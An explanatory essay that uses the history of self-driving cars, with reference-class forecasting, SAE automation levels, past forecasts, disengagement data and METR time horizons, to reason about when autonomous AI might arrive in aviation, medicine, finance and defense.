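# Self-driving cars as a guide to when AI will act alone in aviation, medicine, finance and defense

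## What is being forecast, and how a past case can help

In a self-driving car, software rather than a person steers, brakes and picks the route. By 2007, engineers had such cars driving in traffic through a mock town. The public could not hail one with an empty driver's seat until 2020, and in late 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, still serves only about fourteen cities. The industry had promised far more and much sooner. People who forecast the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and take actions on their own, often cite the delay as a warning.

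Driverless cars took thirteen years to go from a demonstration that they could drive themselves to a service open to the public. A forecaster might use that history to predict roughly the same wait once an AI system has shown that it can fly an airliner, prescribe a drug, run a trading book or select a military target. This assumes that the cars and the new system are alike in the ways that matter, and that what happened to the cars was typical. Forecasters have a standard method for reasoning from past cases, and it shows how much the prediction depends on those two assumptions.

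### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year's work, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula. Minutes later, Kahneman asked Fox how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight years and was never used.

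Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the two ways of guessing the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view extrapolates from the plan, the people and the progress so far. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores most of that and asks how similar efforts turned out. Those efforts form a reference class, a set of past cases close enough to the new one that their outcomes can serve as a forecast. The frequency of an outcome within the class is its base rate. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, then adjusts it for what is known about the particular case. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and refuses to count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class gives a roughly right forecast.

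The adjustment has a simple mathematical form:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes in the past. At 0 the forecaster should just predict the average, and at 1 the forecaster should keep the original estimate. With an average of 8.5 years for the teams that finished, a guess of 2 years, and an illustrative r of 0.3, the forecast is about 6.5 years, before any allowance for the chance of never finishing.

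Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. A planner picks a class of completed projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Of the 172 completed road projects Flyvbjerg had, four in five had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less, so a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32 percent to the estimate. The equivalent figure for rail is 57 percent. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh asked for about £320 million, which already included an allowance for optimism. Consultants applied the rail figure to the base cost and arrived at £400 million.

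Flyvbjerg says planners' own forecasts run low because some planners are sincerely optimistic and others deliberately understate the numbers, since projects that look cheap get funded. The outside view avoids both problems by starting from the outcomes of past projects, though he admits that people who profit from a wrong forecast have little reason to want a better one.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Flyvbjerg wants it broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and he concedes that such a class is difficult to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 papers on the method. The results are favorable on the whole, but one study found that the method beat its rivals only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. There may never be enough cases of rare projects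 such as nuclear power plants. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so researchers estimating the cost of one have to use a class of other projects with similar novelty and complexity. Critics in the same literature add that past frequencies reflect only the risks that somebody has already encountered.

An AI that prescribes drugs likewise belongs to several classes. Like a driverless car, it is a machine that can kill people when it errs. It is also medical software, a competitor to a licensed profession, and a program that a hospital can install without buying a fleet of machines. Past cases in each class may suggest a different timeline. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that some version of it affects every leading interpretation of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as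 personal degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling the forecast a hunch. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. For AI that acts alone, that means asking which features of the cars' history carry over to each domain.

Self-driving cars are a single case, so they can't provide a base rate or show whether thirteen years is typical, quick or slow. The case also wasn't chosen at random. Forecasters cite the cars because they were late, and are less likely to cite technologies that arrived on time. Adding aviation, medicine, finance and defense brings the number of cases to five, which helps, but five is still far fewer than 172.

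A single case can show what causes delays. Self-driving cars took time because of rare events on the road, the burden of proving safety, permits, money and public trust, and a forecaster can ask whether each of these would also delay an AI that trades bonds. The predicted wait should be shorter if a cause is missing from the new domain and longer if it is stronger there.

One case can also give some sense of how much outcomes vary, because many companies attempted the same thing. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, as many as 58 companies at one time held permits to test in the state with a driver aboard. Six have received permits to test without a driver. Three have received permits to deploy driverless cars to the public, and Cruise, a subsidiary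 of General Motors, lost both its driverless permits and then closed its taxi service. As with Fox's 40 percent, a figure for how long the technology took reflects only the companies that survived. The companies are not independent cases, though, because they shared sensors, streets and regulators.

### Levels of driving automation

People use "self-driving" both for a car that keeps itself in lane on a highway and for a car with nobody in it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard most of the industry follows, deprecates the term and sorts driving automation into six levels.

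At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance and partial automation), software handles steering, speed or both, but the human must watch the road and remains the driver. This holds even if the human stops paying attention, because the levels describe the role the designers intended. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) hands control back to a human, with some warning, while a Level 4 system (high automation) must handle the problem without a human, for instance by coming to a safe stop. Level 5 (full automation) removes the remaining limits on where and when the system works. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and nobody sells a Level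 5 car.

Those limits are the system's operational design domain: the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is built and allowed to work alone. A Level 4 claim means little unless the domain is specified, because a slow shuttle on a closed campus and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at rush hour can both be Level 4. The domain can also shrink. Waymo's included freeways in five metropolitan areas until November 2026, when California barred its driverless cars from them and the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

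A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the system and can take over at once. A driverless vehicle has no person on board who is responsible for driving, though it may carry passengers and get help from distant staff. Those staff provide remote assistance if they give advice or instructions while the vehicle controls its own movement, and they drive remotely if they steer and brake from afar. SAE has defined the two separately since 2021. The help from distant staff is easy to overlook. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and prefers to call Waymo's service "highly automated" because of the people behind the scenes.

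### Four milestones, and when the cars reached them

"When will AI fly planes?" has several answers, since autopilots have flown them for decades and every airliner still has a crew. To compare one domain with another, it helps to date the same four milestones in each:

- a convincing demonstration, in which the system does the task under realistic conditions;
- the first permitted operation with no human standing by;
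- routine service, paid or official, that does not depend on special arrangements for each use;
- a large share of the whole activity.

A lag is the number of years between any two of them. For cars, "no human standing by" means no safety driver. A car with remote assistance still qualifies, because a remote assistant cannot grab the wheel.

| Date | Self-driving cars in the United States | Milestone |
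|---|---|---|
| 2004 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, holds a desert race for vehicles without drivers; none finishes | |
| 2005 | Five vehicles complete a 132-mile desert course | |
| 2007 | Six vehicles complete DARPA's Urban Challenge, among other traffic in a mock town | Convincing demonstration |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo | |
| 2017 | Waymo runs cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | No human standing by |
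| 2020 | Waymo opens paid driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area | Routine service |
| 2023–24 | Waymo begins paid driverless rides in San Francisco, then opens them to everyone | |
| Late 2026 | Waymo gives over half a million rides a week | Large share not reached |

On these dates the cars took ten years to get from the demonstration to driverless operation, and three more to reach routine service. Choosing the start and end dates takes judgment. Counting from the 2005 desert race to the full opening of San Francisco in 2024 gives nineteen years, while counting from the start of Google's project in 2009 to routine service in Phoenix gives eleven. Google also sent a blind passenger through Austin alone in 2015, which would move driverless operation two years earlier if a single trip counted. Most of these choices still give a total well over a decade, but the exact figure of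 thirteen years depends on the dates chosen.

Waymo reports more than half a million rides a week and, through June 2026, more than 270 million driverless miles, according to Sataua. Most of the rides are in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles the cars now drive in the state are without a passenger. The fleet is just as concentrated. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, compared with a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

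Counts of the places Waymo serves range from 13 to 15. When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on September 1, 2026, Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, put the total at 14 cities, while Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas the same day. In November, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas, citing the company, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15. The most likely reason is that reporters draw metropolitan boundaries differently or disagree about when a market counts as open. Listed by name, there are 14: San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

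Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and all the miles Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026 add up to less than 0.01% of that. The share would be much larger by a narrower measure, such as taxi rides in San Francisco, so anyone who says that driverless cars have or have not "arrived" should say which measure they mean.

Chinese companies also run driverless taxis. In 2022 Baidu, the search engine company, won permission to charge for rides with no staff on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, about two years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix.

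## The forecasts made for self-driving cars, and how they turned out

Thirteen years was far longer than the companies building the cars expected. In 2012 Google said self-driving cars would be commercially available before 2017. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2016 that a Tesla would be able to drive from New York to Los Angeles without a driver by 2018. In 2017 Tesla said full autonomy was two years away. In 2019 it promised a driverless taxi service for 2020, and in 2021 it promised the technology by the end of that year. Tesla missed all four dates.

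### What companies, officials and researchers predicted

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected those promises, along with other forecasts for the United States, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They searched four databases for work published between 1990 and September 2022 and got 2,421 results. After discarding duplicates and papers on unrelated or narrowly technical subjects, they read 633 in full. Only 100 gave a date for passenger cars, and most of those repeated a date from another source. The researchers traced the citations and kept only sources that made their own forecasts, so that a much-quoted date would count once. That left 43 sources containing 67 forecasts.

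Six of the 67 forecasts date from 1967 to 1997 and concern automated highways, where equipment in the road would have helped guide the cars. In these forecasts, the technology could be ready within ten years, but commercial use was 24 to 35 years off. Of the newer forecasts, 27 said when people would be able to buy or ride in an automated car. The median wait was six years, with a range of zero to 35. Much of that spread arose because the forecasts covered different levels of automation. The median was five years for Level 4 and 13 years for Level 5, a car that could drive anywhere.

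Most of these sources were research organizations or government agencies. Agrawal and colleagues pool the two, so their figures don't show whether officials were more cautious than academics. They gathered company forecasts separately, from news stories and press releases, because there were too many to review systematically. The companies predicted a median wait of four years, with 4.5 years for cars that people would own and 3.5 for taxis and deliveries. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that companies gave earlier dates than outsiders partly to attract investors. They also think outsiders lacked current information and extrapolated from older technologies, such as digital cameras and smartphones.

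Agrawal and colleagues found that by September 2022 nobody had met a forecast date for mass deployment. They list 36 company forecasts and mark 23 as unrealized, six of them Tesla's, but eleven of the others were not due until 2023 or later. Waymo had by then been running a public driverless service around Phoenix for almost two years, which might seem to fit some of the vaguer forecasts of "commercially available" cars. The finding is best supported for what the reviewers call mass deployment, meaning large numbers of cars in many places.

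The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a similar list. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reproduces twenty predictions that were circulating among major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled, even late.

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully automated cars in commercial ride sharing in 2021, though its chief technical officer thought a car without a steering wheel or pedals was unlikely to be on sale to customers before 2025. In 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". In 2021 Ford set a new date of 2022 for a ride service in Austin with Argo AI and Lyft. In October 2022 it gave up on full self-driving and took a $2.7 billion loss.

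Some people in the industry learned from their mistakes. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2014 that his son would never need a driver's license, because self-driving would be everywhere by 2019. In 2019, when he was running his own self-driving company, Aurora, he predicted only that there might be thousands of automated cars on the road by 2024. His second forecast was much closer. According to the International Energy Agency's review *Autonomous vehicles*, the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025 to reach 8,000, so it was below 4,000 at the end of 2024.

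Even Waymo, the company that succeeded, has made an optimistic forecast. In its February announcement, *Ready to Ride* (2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In mid-November it was giving more than half a million, so it would have to nearly double its weekly rides in six weeks.

### The people who expected less

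Executives' promises are easy to find because executives make them in public. Many other people made much more cautious forecasts.

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the chance at 60 percent. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50 percent was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. Because so many people disagreed with him, he made about a dozen similar bets. He lost the bets. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly had such a service, though San Francisco was close.

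This is one man's recollection of the people around him and can't replace a survey of the industry, but it suggests that some people who knew the technology didn't believe the press releases. Collections of forecasts mostly contain chief executives' target dates rather than engineers' private estimates of how likely those dates were to be met.

Christiano now thinks 30 to 40 percent would have been a fair estimate from the evidence available in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. Losing his bets doesn't prove that 60 percent was wrong, since an event with a 60 percent chance fails to happen two times in five. The fact that he made a dozen bets adds little evidence, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

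When Christiano conceded, he made a new forecast, with a median of 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in late February 2026 and announced that it served ten metropolitan areas. If metropolitan areas count, the forecast was off by less than two months.

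If cities are ranked by the population of the city proper, Orlando falls outside the top 50 and the tenth city was Nashville. Waymo added Nashville at some point before September, when its total reached 14 cities, so the wait was at most about 3.2 years. The length of the wait also depends on whether the service had to be open to everyone. In February the four new cities were open only to people Waymo had invited, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) dates the opening to everyone in San Antonio to October 14. None of these readings makes 2.5 years a bad median, since half of all outcomes should fall later than a well-judged median. Christiano gave 3.5 years, which runs to January 2027, for a stricter version in which the service would have to cover more than half of a city's commutes.

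Transport specialists were often cautious as well. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London. Only 10 percent expected Level 4 vehicles to be commonplace on British roads by 2030, and 30 percent said they never would be. Steven Shladover, a pioneer of the field in the United States, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075.

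The general public was more hopeful. Between June 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran 15 online surveys that each asked when most cars in the respondent's country would be able to drive fully automatically. They got usable answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries, and the median was 2030. Thirty-eight students and staff at the researchers' technical university gave a median of 2040.

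In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, between 15 and 22 percent of respondents named 2020, but in 2018 only 3 to 5 percent did. People who took part more than once were slightly more likely to change their answer to a later date (39 percent) than to an earlier one (35 percent). The median answer changed less. It was 2030 in every survey up to 2016, and either 2030 or 2035 in the three begun in 2018. The median respondent therefore expected the cars to be about 16 years away in 2014, and 12 to 17 years away in 2018.

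Most of these surveys didn't define fully automatic driving, so some respondents may have had Tesla's Autopilot in mind, which needs a driver who watches the road. The mix of countries also changed, with Venezuelans rising from 2 percent of the sample to 41 percent. But answers of "2020" also became less common within individual countries, so the changing mix doesn't explain the overall fall.

### A crowd that was wrong, or perhaps right

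One group of forecasters erred in the other direction, at least officially. *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes a tournament that the three ran with the forecasting company Good Judgment from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 people put probabilities on 17 questions about electric and self-driving vehicles. One question, which opened in November 2017, was whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 1, 2018.

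The crowd's forecast started at around 75 percent, fell to about 40 in early December, recovered a little, then dropped in January and settled at 15. On March 13, 2018, the organizers closed the question and scored it as a yes.

The 15 percent was an average of forecasts from people who strongly disagreed. From the start of 2018, almost everyone was more than 80 percent sure of either yes or no, and more people said no than yes. Those who said no cited legal liability, public mistrust and doubts about the technology, while those who said yes cited Waymo's permit and the publicity around its trials in Arizona.

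Whether the crowd was wrong depends on how the question's terms are defined. The organizers had said in advance that a service for Waymo's Early Rider Program, a trial for selected users, would count, and that a Waymo employee could be in the car but not in the driver's seat. If "driverless" and "open to the public" are taken literally, the answer was no, because the service did not open to the public until October 2020.

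The difference is large. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that 0 is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible:

- scored as a yes, 15 percent earns (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72;
- scored as a no, it earns (0 − 0.15)² = 0.02.

The same forecast is therefore either poor or excellent, depending on how one reads the question. The organizers followed their published rules, which forecasters could have read. But the result is weak evidence that informed people underestimated self-driving cars, because many who answered no may have had a harder question in mind.

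On the other self-driving questions, the crowd usually started out optimistic and became less so. It gave General Motors about a 70 percent chance of testing an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018, held that estimate until the end of 2017, and then lowered it to zero. GM didn't test there. In January 2018 the crowd was also 90 percent confident that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in the first half of the year, but the state received 26.

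### Rodney Brooks marks his own work

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He has worked in robotics since the 1970s and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Many readers thought his dates very pessimistic.

| What Brooks predicted for the United States | No earlier than | What happened |
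|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 14 cities in late 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to it in San Francisco in 2024 |

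Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if the event comes early. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2025 is correct if it happens in 2025, in 2060 or never. A run of successes therefore shows that he wasn't too pessimistic, but gives little evidence about whether he was too optimistic. He concedes that he was a little too optimistic overall.

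Brooks grants that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like the one he had predicted would not arrive before 2032, but he doesn't mark the prediction as wrong. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what was promised but rely on people behind the scenes, as Waymo's service does on its remote staff. He has a similar objection to counting the first row. It is fair to ask whether a car that gets remote help is driverless, but Brooks introduced the category seven years after making the predictions, and it lets him avoid marking them as wrong.

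In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks loosened his rule and counted services with remote help toward the 50-city prediction, which he declared correct eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and saw no way for it to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since reached 14, so it would need to grow about three and a half times in a year to reach 50. That is still very unlikely, and the prediction looks safe. But if services with remote help count for the 50 cities, they should count for San Francisco too, and then Brooks was at least eight years too pessimistic about the most important item on his list.

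### A forecast that is still open

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group, acknowledges that earlier predictions were too optimistic. It forecasts large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. It expects automation to reach private cars much later, with only about 4 percent of new cars sold in 2035 having Level 4 automation, or 7.5 percent if the technology advances unusually fast.

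If that is roughly right, many older forecasts will prove far too high. Most of the market-share predictions that Agrawal and colleagues found put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 percent of all cars on the road by 2030. Cars last many years, so a technology with 4 percent of new sales in 2035 would be in a much smaller share of all cars.

The taxi forecast, by contrast, already looks cautious. The World Economic Forum counted six cities with significant fleets in 2024 and expected 13 or more in 2025–26. The IEA put the number of cities with robotaxis at around 20 in 2025, and Waymo alone added nine in 2026. Going from 20 cities to 40 by 2035 takes only two new cities a year, and reaching 80 takes six. But the World Economic Forum doesn't say how many cars make a fleet "large", and the total will reach 40 much sooner if it includes places like Denver, where Waymo has a few dozen cars.

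Boston Consulting Group has since published a forecast that is easier to check because it counts vehicles. *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* forecasts about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035, and between 700,000 and 3 million worldwide. The world's fleet had 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by 56 percent a year for ten years to reach the low figure and by 81 percent a year to reach the high one. It more than doubled in 2025, though a small fleet is much easier to double than a large one.

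### Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait

People who cite self-driving cars as a warning often have in mind a rule of thumb that developers' time estimates should be doubled or tripled. Dividing the time something took by the time forecast for it makes the rule exact.

ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of forecast)

Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait gives a ratio of 1 for a forecast that was on time, and a higher ratio for one that was too early. In 2012, Google forecast that self-driving cars would take about five years. If the opening of a public driverless service in 2020 counts as their arrival, they took eight years, and the ratio is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6.

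The answer depends on the event. The table below shows the answers, calculated using whole years, for Google, for Ford's 2016 promise of a service in 2021, and for Christiano's 2016 bet on ten cities by 2023.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | First driverless operation (2017) | Public service (2020) | Ten US cities (2026) | Large share of driving (not reached by 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | 5 years | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | more than 2.8 |
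| Ford, 2016 | 5 years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | more than 2.0 |
| Christiano, 2016 | 7 years | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | more than 1.4 |

Self-driving cars took as long as Google forecast, 60 percent longer, or nearly three times as long, depending on what "commercially available" meant. Christiano said exactly what he was predicting, so the only fair score in his row is 1.4, meaning it took 1.4 times as long as he forecast. That overrun was modest, but he still lost a dozen bets on the forecast.

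The ratio in Ford's row is 0.8 because Waymo opened a public driverless service before 2021. Ford itself never opened one. If only Ford's own cars count, the ratio was already 2.0 in 2026, and it may keep rising forever because the company has left the business. Anyone applying such a ratio to another field has to decide whether the forecast concerns one company or the whole industry.

The last column contains only minimums, because the wait it measures has not ended. Google's figure will pass 3.0 if nothing changes by the end of 2027. Averaging only the complete ratios would make forecasters look better than they were, because it would leave out the forecasts with the longest waits. Unmet forecasts need to be counted as minimums, much as medical researchers count survival times for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The researchers record each patient as having survived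 at least that long, and use methods that take the "at least" into account.

The average is biased the other way when famous forecasts are more likely to be counted and they are famous for being late. Suppose three waits turn out to be half as long as predicted, exactly as long, and twice as long. The ratios of actual to predicted wait are 0.5, 1 and 2, which show no general tendency to be early or late. If journalists remember only the embarrassing forecast, the record will contain only the 2, and readers will conclude that everything takes twice as long as predicted. Musk's promises, the best-known forecasts about self-driving cars, are among the least accurate.

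Brooks's prediction about San Francisco is quoted much less often. In 2018 he predicted that a self-driving taxi able to go anywhere within its area was at least 14 years away. If Waymo's service counts, it took six years, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was at most 0.43. Multiplying his forecast by Google's ratio of 1.6 to correct for the industry's habitual optimism would have moved the date from 2032 to 2040 and increased the error from eight years to sixteen.

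## Disengagements and crashes: what the driving data can predict

A forecaster who distrusts companies' promises can look instead at how well their cars drove, using two public records in the United States. Until April 2026, California required companies to report how often their test cars stopped driving themselves for safety reasons. Federal regulators have required crash reports since 2021. Many people have used the California figures to predict when a company would be ready to remove its drivers, and people have long used the crash reports to argue over whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

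### What California counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. In a driverless test car, it meant switching off the technology to protect the car, its occupants or the public. Companies with testing permits had to report every disengagement and its circumstances each year, along with the miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode. News reports cited miles per disengagement, which is those miles divided by the number of disengagements.

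Companies did not have to report disengagements for much of the driving done with their systems. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for the last set of reports, lists exemptions for private roads, other states, simulation and any system below Level 3. Tesla's customers were using Level 2 software all over the state, but the company's own testing in 2019 came to a single 12-mile trip without a disengagement. Cars in public service were also exempt because they ran under a deployment permit instead of a testing permit. Remote assistance didn't count as a disengagement, because a car stays in autonomous mode while a distant worker advises it.

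The table combines figures from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Claims Journal, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's analysis of the last filings, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 5,600 miles | | | |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | | | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | about 1,700 | |
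| 2024 | | | | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | closed | 60,682 | 646 |

Waymo's figure nearly doubled in 2018, rose by a fifth in 2019, and then rose by only 45 percent over the next six years. In those six years the company grew from a small service near Phoenix, usually with safety drivers aboard, to hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. The California reports show little of that progress, most likely because Waymo's most reliable driving had moved into public service, which the reports don't count. Waymo's 2025 filing covers 3.3 million miles, whereas its cars drove 61.5 million between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

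Miles per disengagement was also a poor way to rank companies. Waymo and Cruise were within 9 percent of each other in 2019, but Cruise lost its permits four years later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In 2025 Zoox's figure was three times Waymo's, though only Waymo had a permit to deploy driverless cars to the public. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its true figure could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Even the low end is twice Waymo's figure, which suggests that the two companies were testing under different conditions or counting disengagements differently.

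### Routes, drivers and the end of the reports

Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles on the highway. It averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement if half its miles are downtown, and about 6,900 if a tenth are. A company can therefore more than triple its average by driving more of its miles on the highway, without changing the software. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs or on freeways.

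Safety drivers also had discretion. Brad Templeton, the self-driving car consultant who wrote the Robohub article, explains that companies train them to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which means many disengagements prevent nothing. The software also switches itself off when an internal check fails, often over a fault it could have handled. Waymo replayed its disengagements in simulation to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The state's figures counted each disengagement equally, whether the simulated result was no problem, a harmless drift out of an empty lane, or a crash.

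Urmson, by then at Aurora, warned that judging companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers feel pressure over each decision. Companies had commercial reasons to attack a figure that could embarrass them. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, found some of their objections disingenuous and thought they could have explained each event more fully. But the DMV itself said that nobody should use the reports to compare companies.

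Disengagement figures were hard to interpret. Nuro's cars averaged about 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 (103 in 210,544 miles) and about 646 in 2025 (244 in 157,561 miles). Consumer Watchdog took this drop as evidence that Nuro wasn't ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. That may be right, but harder routes, new software or more cautious safety drivers could also have caused it.

California dropped disengagement reports on April 28, 2026, as part of a larger set of new rules. The state's DMV had said other measures would give a more precise picture of events that matter for safety. Companies must now report their miles, crashes, failures of the driving system and "immobilizations", whether their cars are in testing or in public service. A driverless car is immobilized if it stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. For test cars, companies must also report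 hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 meters per second.

The new measures cover the taxis that the old ones missed but still leave out most remote assistance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly says the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count as immobilizations.

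### Tesla's disengagements as a time horizon

Disengagements also offer a way to compare driving with other AI tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the length of task a system can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. It calls this length the system's time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extended the measure from software engineering to other fields, including driving.

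METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It took its data from a website that combines surveys and two tracking apps for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a system that drivers must supervise. Assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, it converted the distance between disengagements into time. If disengagements come at a constant rate and are on average m minutes apart, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). Setting this to one half gives the time horizon:

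t = m × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 m

A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50 percent time horizon of 69 minutes. METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. In software and reasoning, horizons doubled every two to six months.

A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At 0.6 doublings a year, that takes about 17 years. At one doubling every four months, it takes a little over three years, and the range of two to six months per doubling gives from under two years to five.

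The figure of 0.6 describes only Tesla's driver assistance. METR had no usable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure leaves out the cars that reached the milestones. Tesla's owners may also use the software mostly where they know it works. These gaps weaken the figure both as an explanation of why self-driving cars were slow and as a reason to expect other AI systems to be much faster.

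Waymo's California filings are a poor substitute, but they show that its miles per disengagement grew by 0.62 doublings a year from 2017 to 2019, almost the same as Tesla's rate. From 2019 to 2025, the growth slowed to 0.09 doublings a year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take more than a century. Yet Waymo's service expanded enormously during those years, so the growth rate of miles per disengagement is of little help in predicting how soon a company can remove its drivers.

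METR's driving data came from real roads, whereas all its other data came from benchmarks, which people design to be cheap to run and easy to score. METR expects real work to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks, but it didn't know whether progress on real work was also slower. Some of the difference between its results for cars and software may therefore come from comparing real-world data with benchmark data. In May 2026, METR also added a warning to its current software results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

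A 50 percent horizon is also a strange standard for a taxi. If disengagements come at a constant rate, the horizon for 99 percent success is about one sixty-ninth as long, so a car with a 50 percent horizon of 69 minutes has a 99 percent horizon of one minute. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons for software agents because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects those horizons to follow a similar trend.

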